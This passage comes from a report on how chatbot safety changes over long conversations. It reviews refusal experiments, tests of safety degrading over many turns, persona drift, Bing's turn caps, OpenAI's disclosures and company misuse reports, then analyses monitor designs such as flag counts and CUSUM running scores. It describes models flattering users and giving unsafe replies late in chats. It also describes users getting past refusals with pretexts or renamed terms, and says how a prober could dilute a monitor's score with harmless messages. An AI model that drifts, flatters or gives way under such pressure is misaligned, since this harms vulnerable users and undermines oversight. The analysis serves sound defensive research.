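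| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

One harmless exchange made all nine models less willing to answer, by about 18 points on average (second column versus first), so having an earlier turn is not enough by itself to weaken a model. The extreme request made Claude Opus 5 more than twice as likely to answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

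These results may not carry over to dangerous requests, because the questions asked only for an opinion. Jordan tried the same approach with requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks. None of the six became significantly more willing to answer after refusing a larger request, and Claude Opus 5 became 13.3 points less willing.

One earlier exchange seems to change little about how a model reacts to a harmful request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) measured an internal signal that a model is about to refuse. The signal appeared for 93.0% of harmful requests sent on their own and for 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. It doesn't directly measure how many of the requests the model answered, and the conversations were only two turns long.

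Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested much longer inputs without any conversation. They gave AI agents harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools and padded these tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text. Each request appeared only once, so retries and better wording could not explain any change in the agents' behavior.

The models' refusal rates again moved in different directions when random text followed the task. GPT-4.1 nano's rose from about 5% to 40%, GPT-5's stayed very high, and Grok 4 Fast's fell. The paper gives conflicting figures for Grok's fall, from about 80% to 10% in the abstract but by half in the results section.

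Grok 4 Fast's fewer refusals did not mean more harm, because by 200,000 tokens its performance on the harmful tasks had collapsed and it could no longer complete even the harmless ones. The researchers suspected that GPT-4.1 nano's extra refusals might not be about safety either. Very long padding seems to disrupt a model's behaviour in general, so a change in refusals at that length is weak evidence about its safety training.

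### Conversations of 51 turns

OpenAI has reported that its safeguards can become less reliable in long chats, but most experiments on jailbreaks stop within ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in much longer conversations. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and the other about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original goal.

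The study measures length by depth, which counts every message separately and starts from 0, so depths 1, 11 and 101 are the replies in turns 1, 6 and 51. For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 paths through each conversation. For the long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic judge rated safe.

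| Model and request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are failure rates at particular turns, not running totals, so they don't automatically rise with more turns. The conversations also continued after an unsafe reply, so early endings couldn't have changed the mix of conversations at later turns.

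The simulated user didn't become more openly harmful either. From around turns 16 to 21 onwards, the judge rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation's history matters, not only the latest message. But they acknowledge that a mild-looking follow-up such as "tell me more" can still be effective.

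Extra chances could still explain much of the decline if a model that has given way once tends to keep giving way. In an invented example, a model starts out safe. At each turn, it has a 15% chance of moving from safe to unsafe replies and a 5% chance of moving back. The share of conversations with a safe reply then changes from one turn to the next according to

s(t + 1) = 0.85 × s(t) + 0.05 × (1 − s(t)).

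The share falls from 100% at turn 1 to 50% at turn 6 and 25% at turn 51. The last two figures are within the ranges Salmani and Lewis measured (38–61% and 15–44%). In this example, a push at turn 50 is no more likely to make the model give way than one at turn 2. The share falls because the model has had more chances to give way and rarely recovers once it has.

Rare recovery is plausible because only a fifth of the unsafe conversations in *TAF-MED* returned to a safe reply at the next turn. But the invented model levels off by about turn 20, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of the long conversations they plotted. If that late decline is real, something besides rare recovery was also weakening the model they tested. The researchers could check by calculating, for each turn, the share of previously safe conversations that received an unsafe reply. If that share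 rose at later turns, persistence after the first failure could not be the whole explanation.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Two requests are too few to show how common the problem is. The models are small, with 3 to 26 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading commercial ones. The simulated user never gives up or changes the subject, whereas people in Kireyev's data usually left after one refusal.

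The results also depend on a single automatic judge, and such judges can become less reliable as text gets longer. *LongGuard* (2026) tested classifiers of this kind on texts of roughly 250 to 32,000 tokens. The share of unsafe content they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe content barely changed. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the harmful part.

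A judge that reads the whole conversation may overlook unsafe replies at later turns if they are surrounded by harmless text, in which case safety would decline more steeply than measured. However, the conversations in this experiment were full of harmful requests, so there was less harmless text to hide unsafe replies. Those requests could also have made the judge too strict. Human ratings of a sample of early and late replies would show which error was larger.

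### Continuations of real conversations

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real users' messages instead of simulated ones. It found 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. For each turn, 16 models received the real conversation up to that point and wrote their own reply.

The study concerns social behaviour rather than jailbreaks. A reply could fail if the chatbot flattered the user, pretended to have human experiences or presented itself as a substitute for other people. Probably few of these users were testing boundaries, so the results bear on whether models fail during ordinary conversation.

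Every model that the researchers tested both ways failed at least one check in a larger share of these conversations than of single opening messages. Grok 4.7, the best performer, did so in 39% of the conversations and 32% of the single messages. Huang and colleagues point out that this is partly because each conversation gave a model several replies in which to fail.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra replies could account for all of the increase. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of individual checks on opening messages. If it gave two independent replies at that rate, it would fail 1 − 0.862² = 26% of checks at least once, more than the 20.1% measured in the longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks on opening messages, which would give 35% over two replies, compared with a measured 24.0%.

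This doesn't prove that the models stayed equally reliable. A model's replies in one conversation are not independent. The researchers also chose conversations with a harmless start, so the first reply carried less risk than usual, and they chose ones in which ChatGPT later failed, which makes later failures more likely for other models too. The increase could therefore overstate or understate any effect of conversation length.

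Some models did noticeably worse relative to others in the longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but 11th on continuations, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from sixth to 14th. Both imitated human speech and flattered users far more often in the continuations, which a test using only opening messages would not have shown.

### Why a longer context might weaken a model

Several mechanisms could make a model less safe as a conversation goes on, and not all of them depend on the conversation's length. For example, a model may tend to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Jordan uses this idea to interpret the experiment with refused requests. Jordan also cites earlier work in which hundreds of examples of compliance in the context made models more likely to comply, while examples of refusal made attacks less successful.

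If consistency is the main cause, what the model has already said matters more than how many turns have passed. A long conversation of firm refusals could then be safer than a short one with a single concession. Jordan also cites multilingual tests in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. But that comparison is observational, and requests the model refuses at turn 1 are probably harder to get answered anyway.

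Salmani and Lewis mention two other possibilities. Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so repeated pressure may gradually lead them to comply. They also use information unevenly across a long text and may give too little weight to an early warning or refusal. Safety training may add to both problems because developers mostly use short examples. The experiments with long conversations do not separate these causes.

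Another proposed explanation is persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developer trained it to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other and drifted significantly within eight rounds.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in three open models by tracking how closely their internal activity matched their usual assistant character. All three drifted in simulated conversations about therapy or the nature of AI. Llama 3.3 70B was most stable when helping with writing, while Gemma 2 27B drifted somewhat on writing tasks, perhaps because users asked for particular creative voices. If length alone caused drift, it should have been equal across topics.

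Commercial models also drift in long working sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations by having them continue from long records of AI coding work. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Most of the change was in the models' tone and how they described themselves, which is different from giving unsafe replies. Replacing the earlier context with a summary did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder of the assistant's role largely did.

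## What companies report from deployed chatbots

Microsoft and OpenAI have said their chatbots became less reliable in long conversations with real users. This agrees with the experiments on long conversations, but neither company has published how often its chatbot failed at each turn.

Most of the companies' evidence about users comes from case reports on criminals, spies and propagandists. Many of these people had a harmful aim before they sent their first message, and some changed tactics after a refusal. None of the cases below shows a sincere user beginning to test the chatbot's limits partway through a conversation.

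### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone.

Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, though Microsoft said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't run into it.

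Only the first cause is about length. The second depends on what the user writes, though a longer session gives the user more chances to write it. Microsoft thanked testers for testing the service's limits and mentioned a few two-hour sessions, so in some of the conversations that went wrong, users probably wanted that result. In its account, Microsoft doesn't separate these conversations from ordinary ones that ran long.

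The company then limited each session to five turns and each person to 50 turns a day. A session was a single conversation, because Bing cleared the context at the end. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says the company set the cap because long sessions caused confusion. It adds that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages are 25 turns.

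The cap seemed much stricter than the problem required, since Microsoft had reported trouble only in chats of about 15 turns or more. Testers soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post from later that month, that it had acted on "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. It began to relax the limit at once. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) lists the increases in March, and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports the one in June.

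| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| Late February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Within a month, Microsoft had raised the cap on conversation length to the point where the problems had started, and by June it had doubled it. During this time, Microsoft also let users choose a more precise or more creative tone, and said it had corrected behaviour that made some replies seem defensive or adversarial. Without failure rates from before and after each change, there is no way to tell whether the cap prevented many bad replies or whether later versions produced fewer of them in long conversations.

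Anyone who reached the cap also had to start a new conversation, whether they wanted to keep testing the chatbot's boundaries or finish a long task.

### OpenAI's statements about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. OpenAI published this in August 2025, after The New York Times reported on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (Edwards, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, 2025).

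In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The example describes a change in ChatGPT's behavior, whether or not the user's behavior also changed. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or how many messages it took. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and the company said it was working on safeguards that would keep working within long conversations and across separate ones.

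Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of serious distress or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
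| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the users in the first and third rows send as many messages as everyone else, roughly a seventh of the first group's messages show possible psychosis or mania (0.01/0.07), and roughly a fifth of the third group's show heightened attachment (0.03/0.15). People in these states may well write more than average, in which case the true fractions are smaller. Either way, most of their messages would look ordinary, and a monitor that read one message at a time would usually find nothing in them. The suicide figures don't allow the same calculation, because OpenAI included only explicit signs when it counted users.

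These rates measure signs of distress, not probing. A person whose messages grow more desperate over an evening isn't trying to find out what the chatbot will refuse, even if they rephrase a refused question several times. OpenAI also doesn't report the turn at which the signs first appeared, so its figures can't show whether distress usually grew during a conversation or was there from the start.

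Detecting such rare signs produces many false positives. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a test that is right 99.9% of the time would flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The estimates in the table depend on how OpenAI balanced false positives against missed cases, and the company warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve.

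### How the October tests were built

OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5, released in October 2025, gave inadequate replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm 65% less often in real use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the same subject, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by 61%.

OpenAI created a separate test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Its latest models stayed above 95% reliability. The company also compared versions on long conversations containing requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and found that the October version was safer and that its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This is the closest any of these companies comes to reporting a failure rate by turn, but it covers test conversations,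 not real traffic.

The improvements OpenAI reports are hard to interpret because of how it designed its tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard safety tests were built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. On the new mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 scored 27% and the October version 93%. Older models will do badly on a test made from their own mistakes, and a newer model can score much higher partly because the test leaves out the different mistakes it makes. OpenAI says the error rates are not representative of normal traffic.

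The addendum also describes tests in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreak texts into harmful requests. The share of safe replies rose from 93–97% in August to 96–98% in October, depending on the subject. OpenAI reported these results by type of request, not by turn, so they don't show whether a jailbreak is more likely to work late in a conversation.

### Safety notes that carry over between conversations

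In May 2026, OpenAI announced two changes to help ChatGPT detect danger that becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

In one change, OpenAI trained the model to interpret a request in light of what the user had written earlier in the conversation. For example, asking when a shop closes is normally harmless, but not if the user has spent the past hour writing about hurting someone who works there. The model should then refuse to give the harmful detail, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help, while still answering the question normally for other users.

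The other change deals with people who open a new conversation. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that raised a serious concern. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if the note is relevant to a serious safety risk. Without one, if the user asked about the shop the next day in the first message of a new chat, there would be nothing to suggest a problem. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not meant for personalisation. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and for how long.

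OpenAI reported four gains in how often the model gave the intended safe reply. It gave no starting scores and didn't say whether the gains were relative or in percentage points. Because a score can't exceed 100%, a gain of 50% means the starting score was at most 67% (100/1.5) if the gain was relative, or at most 50% if it was in percentage points.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible old score, if relative | Highest possible old score, if in points |
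|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |

On either reading, ChatGPT had failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That minimum doesn't follow if OpenAI meant a 50% cut in unsafe replies, but that isn't the natural reading of its wording. The smaller gain for harm to others could mean the training helped less there, or the model had less room to improve.

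Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported reliability above 95% in long conversations. Both results can be correct because the tests were different, and OpenAI designed the May tests around hard cases where the risk emerged over time. A reliability figure for long conversations therefore means little unless we know which conversations were tested, and neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

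OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can carry over into the user's next conversation. A novelist who wrote a violent scene on Monday might get a guarded reply to a harmless question on Tuesday without knowing why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the notes, but people whom a note misdescribes are probably too rare to affect that result. The company didn't report how many sincere users the system treats with suspicion.

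The notes currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and computer security, where people who hide their purpose are a bigger part of the problem.

### Letting the chatbot end a conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes a limit based on what the user does rather than on the number of turns. Since August 2025, these models have been able to end chats in Anthropic's consumer apps. Claude is supposed to do this only when the user asks for it or as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It is not supposed to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

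The last condition separates persistent abuse from distress. Someone in a crisis may send many messages that Claude cannot fully answer, and a rule that closed the chat after a fixed number of refusals would cut that person off.

The feature does little to stop a determined user, who can open a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there, much as some of the automated attacks in *MT-JailBench* did. Editing also means that turn counts can understate persistence, since a user's tenth attempt at a request may still be at turn 2 of its branch.

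Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly to protect Claude in case AI models have welfare that matters. In tests before release, Claude showed aversion to harmful requests mostly when users persisted despite repeated refusals. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, and it has not said how often Claude ends a conversation or how many turns usually precede it.

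### Harmful aims before the first message

The companies' misuse reports describe banned users, many of whom arrived with a plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a pro-Russian propaganda effort built around a radio station in the Central African Republic. Because the operator reused templates and standing instructions, Anthropic concluded that most of the planning had happened before any prompt reached Claude.

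This operator was fairly open with the chatbot, telling Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points whenever they generated content. Yet most of the resulting text read like ordinary local journalism. A toxicity score would probably not have detected the operator's aim at any turn, although it was there from the start.

Hackers may also open with a pretext. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes misuse moving to an industrial scale. Google saw some groups linked to China and North Korea begin with an invented persona, such as a security expert, to get help finding software flaws. In a conversation log, this would appear as a jailbreak attempt in the first turn.

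A chatbot user may be serving someone else's harmful aim without knowing it. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. If an employee had used a chatbot for this research, their messages would have been sincere throughout the conversation.

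### New tactics after a refusal

In November 2025, Google published the clearest account of what someone did after a refusal. A hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that had already been broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. When the hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal contest in which people practise breaking into systems, Gemini gave useful information. The hacker appeared to learn from this and used the same pretext for several weeks when asking for help with phishing and other attacks.

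The hacker's first request was already part of an attack, so the refusal changed how they asked but didn't turn a sincere user into a prober. Once the hacker knew that the pretext worked, they could open later conversations with it, which would move their probing to turn 1.

Anthropic reports similar changes of approach in the Central African case. The operator used Claude to score staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. The operator later asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

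OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes ChatGPT refusing to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for a group that also wanted posts about electricity prices. When a second group asked for a system to monitor public opinion online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. The report doesn't show whether either group tried again with different wording, gave up or went to another chatbot.

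The operators in these reports had jobs to finish or money to make, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary users behave. In Kireyev's data, most ordinary users left the conversation after a refusal.

### Misuse across many conversations and accounts

A single conversation often contains only a small part of an operation. Anthropic found propaganda groups that saved their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A Chinese-speaking hacking group stored its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could pick up where the last one ended. The first turn of such a session continues a project that may have been running for weeks.

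Other operators divided their work between accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking hackers who opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used them for one-off sessions to make small improvements to their malware. In a separate case, OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts to one Russian-speaking operator developing password-stealing tools. A monitor reviewing any one of these sessions alone might mistake it for ordinary debugging.

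In the largest example, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a coordinated attempt to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Distilling a model means using its replies to copy its abilities. This can be done with ordinary questions, so the harm may lie in the number of requests rather than in any one conversation.

Anthropic also describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners. The history of such an account would mix the owner's sincere use with the hacktivist's attacks. Following people across services is even harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

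Counting turns makes even less sense when the model works as an agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In the most automated operations that Anthropic reports, agents broke into systems and stole data for hours or days with minimal human input. A person may send one message at the start and read the results at the end, so that the whole operation happens within a single turn.

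Companies mostly respond to violations by acting against the account or the person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that after finding a serious violation, the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This makes sense if the person's harmful aim extends beyond one conversation. Because companies respond this way, their published totals count accounts and operations, and can't be converted into a rate per turn.

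### Which cases become public

OpenAI and Anthropic see far more than any researcher working with a public log, but outsiders see only the cases the companies choose to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic looks for suspicious activity with its own detection tools and also gets leads from partners and public sources. The Central African case began with a tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) also describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp.

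This selection probably distorts the timing. An organised group that runs for months leaves more evidence and makes a more interesting report than a student who tries three jailbreaks in one evening, and it is also more likely to plan ahead. Published cases therefore tend to overstate how much misuse begins before the first message or involves many accounts, and they leave out most of the casual probing that people admit to in surveys. The chat logs don't have this particular bias, so their early peak in flagged messages is better evidence about ordinary users.

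Even the larger counts come from a selected group. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about what each had done. They worked from a summary of each account's activity, sorted by hacking technique rather than message order. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year they studied. They think better detection may explain part of this rise. A similar count by turn would have the same weakness, because if a monitor got better at reading long conversations, more people would appear to turn to misuse late in a conversation.

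Companies have a record of each account over time, which the public logs lack. They could use it to calculate onset rates and publish the rates without revealing anyone's messages. Stolen keys and throwaway accounts would hide some of the most determined attackers, but few ordinary users resort to either.

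## Should monitoring depend on turn position and conversation length?

A monitor can judge each message alone, use stricter thresholds at chosen turns, count flags, score the whole conversation, or carry information from one conversation to the next. The evidence favours basing alarms on what a user has written so far, and turn position adds little to that. Conversation length matters, mainly because a long conversation gives the monitor more chances to flag a sincere user by mistake.

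| Design | Catches | Misses | Computation | Privacy | Sincere users most likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | Openly harmful requests at any turn | Vague follow-ups and requests split into harmless parts | Low | Needs no record | Those whose single messages look alarming |
| Stricter thresholds at chosen turns | Weaker signs of probing at those turns | The same, plus weak signs at other turns | Low | Needs only the turn number | Those who write sensitive messages at those turns |
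| Counting flags | Repeated attempts | Probers whose messages never trigger a flag | Low | Keeps a tally | Those with long conversations |
| Whole conversation | Gradual escalation | Attacks spread over several conversations | High if the monitor rereads everything | Processes the full text | Those who discuss a sensitive subject at length |
| Between conversations | Retries in a new chat | People who change accounts, unless the system compares all users | Storage and searching | Keeps records about people, or compares everyone's requests | Heavy users and people who share an account |

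### What one flag is worth

In a hypothetical example, a monitor flags 60% of probing messages and 2% of sincere ones, and 1% of conversations are probing throughout. Of 10,000 opening messages, 100 come from probers and 9,900 from sincere users. The monitor flags 60 of the probers' messages and 198 of the sincere ones, so a flagged message has a 23% chance (60/258) of coming from a prober. If a company closed every conversation whose opening message was flagged, about three quarters of the conversations it closed would be with sincere users.

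Two flags are much stronger evidence than one. Each flag multiplies the odds of probing by 0.6/0.02 = 30. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 30 to 99 after one flag, and reach 900 to 99 after two, which is a probability of 90%.

The 90% figure holds only if the two flags are independent, but false flags probably cluster on certain users, as in the Gandalf example. A nurse who asks several questions about lethal doses could easily trigger both. Suppose that after one false flag, a sincere user's next message has a 30% chance of triggering another, instead of 2%. Two flags in a row then raise the chance that the user is probing to only 38%.

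Monitors that judge messages separately also tend to react late. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on automated attacks that escalate over several turns. On the main test set, the monitors wrongly flagged 14.7% to 22.4% of harmless conversations. When they did flag an attack, they did so on average after the model had complied. The harmless conversations covered the same subjects as the attacks, so the false positive rate would probably be lower in everyday chat.

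Some attacks contain no message that a monitor could reasonably flag. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes users who ask a series of acceptable technical questions whose answers add up to a forbidden procedure. Lowering the threshold for flagging single messages would catch these questions, but it would also flag everyone who asks one of them for an ordinary reason.

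### Why a count must allow for length

The simplest way to combine evidence from several messages is to raise an alarm at the second flag. The table applies the binomial formula from the Gandalf example to the invented monitor. It shows how likely a sincere conversation is to collect at least two false flags, and how likely a conversation with exactly two flags is to be probing if probers probe at every turn.

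| Turns | Sincere conversations with two or more flags | Chance of probing, given exactly two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 6.0% | close to 0 |
| 50 | 26% | close to 0 |

Two flags in two messages are strong evidence of probing, but a sincere user would collect close to two in fifty messages by chance. A user who probed at all fifty turns would trigger about thirty. A monitor that stops every conversation at two flags, regardless of length, would stop a quarter of sincere 50-turn conversations.

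Averaging the scores of all messages may seem an obvious correction, but it goes too far. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every message gets the same score, the average equals that score however many messages there are. Twenty mildly suspicious messages in a row would look no worse than one. Corll's alternative is

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages flagged + bonuses,

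with an alarm at 0.7. The bonuses are for several kinds of suspicious phrase, for steady escalation and for near-identical retries. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase reach 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and trigger an alarm. One message scoring 0.3 among four gives 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41 and does not.

The method looks for fixed word patterns and needs no language model, so it takes very little compute. In a test on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. Both figures probably overstate how well it works. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from known jailbreak phrases of the kinds the patterns look for. Nearly all the harmless conversations were WildChat conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which leaves out many sincere users with alarming questions. The method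 caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which were written in innocuous language.

Using the share of flagged messages also makes it harder to catch a user who escalates midway. Of the 54 attacks that Corll's method missed, 15 opened with harmless messages and escalated later. If a user writes 20 sincere messages and then 5 that each score 0.5, only 20% of the messages are flagged. The total score is 0.59, which is below the alarm level unless a bonus applies.

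### A running score for users who change midway

Statisticians have long studied how to detect a change at an unknown time. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, the aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while rarely raising a false one. A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. It keeps a running score S that rises with each suspicious observation, falls with each normal one and never drops below zero:

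S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t)).

For the invented monitor, x is ln(0.6/0.02) = +3.4 for a flagged message and ln(0.4/0.98) = −0.9 for an unflagged one. The alarm level in this example is 5. The table shows a user who is sincere for eight turns, is falsely flagged once, at turn 3, and starts probing at turn 9.

| Turn | User | Monitor | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sincere | Clean | 0 |
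| 3 | Sincere | Flag | 3.4 |
| 4 | Sincere | Clean | 2.5 |
| 5 | Sincere | Clean | 1.6 |
| 6 | Sincere | Clean | 0.7 |
| 7–8 | Sincere | Clean | 0 |
| 9 | Probing | Flag | 3.4 |
| 10 | Probing | Clean (missed) | 2.5 |
| 11 | Probing | Flag | 5.9, alarm |

Four clean messages were enough to cancel the false flag, whereas a two-flag rule would have raised the alarm at turn 9. The floor at zero matters for users whose behavior changes late in a conversation. Without it, a user with 20 clean messages would have a score of about −18 and could then trigger six flags in a row without raising the alarm. With the floor, two flags in a row are enough to raise it.

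The score also gives an estimate of when the change happened. The usual estimate is the last point at which the score was zero, as described in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the text within a single prompt. In the example, that is turn 8, just before the probing began. Researchers could use the same method to estimate when probing starts in chat logs, though the estimate would be rough in conversations of only a few turns.

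With an alarm level of 5, the running score would wrongly stop about 0.3% of sincere 5-turn conversations and 5% of sincere 50-turn ones, compared with 0.4% and 26% under the two-flag rule. It detects probing almost as quickly. If a user starts to probe at every turn, the running score raises an alarm within five probing messages 89% of the time, compared with 91% for a fresh two-flag count.

Conversation length still matters because each additional turn brings roughly a 1 in 900 chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level reduces this risk, but the monitor then takes longer to catch real probers. The running score also reacts to flags that come close together, so the nurse with several questions about doses would trigger it. A prober could send enough harmless messages between attempts to bring the score back to zero.

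Yan and colleagues tested a running score on chat conversations. Their system estimates the risk at each turn from the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model and adds up the evidence with CUSUM. When the evidence is unclear, it simulates how the conversation might continue. On the main test set, it caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations.

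Without CUSUM, the system caught 93.8% of attacks and raised the alarm earlier, 1.49 turns before compliance, but false positives rose to 13.8%. CUSUM's running score therefore reduced false alarms, but it also delayed detection and caused the system to miss more attacks. When the system simulated only hostile continuations, it wrongly flagged 25.6% of harmless conversations.

Real users might trigger more false alarms than this test suggests. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers regenerated any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn, but sincere users sometimes send messages that such classifiers would flag.

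### Monitors that read the whole conversation

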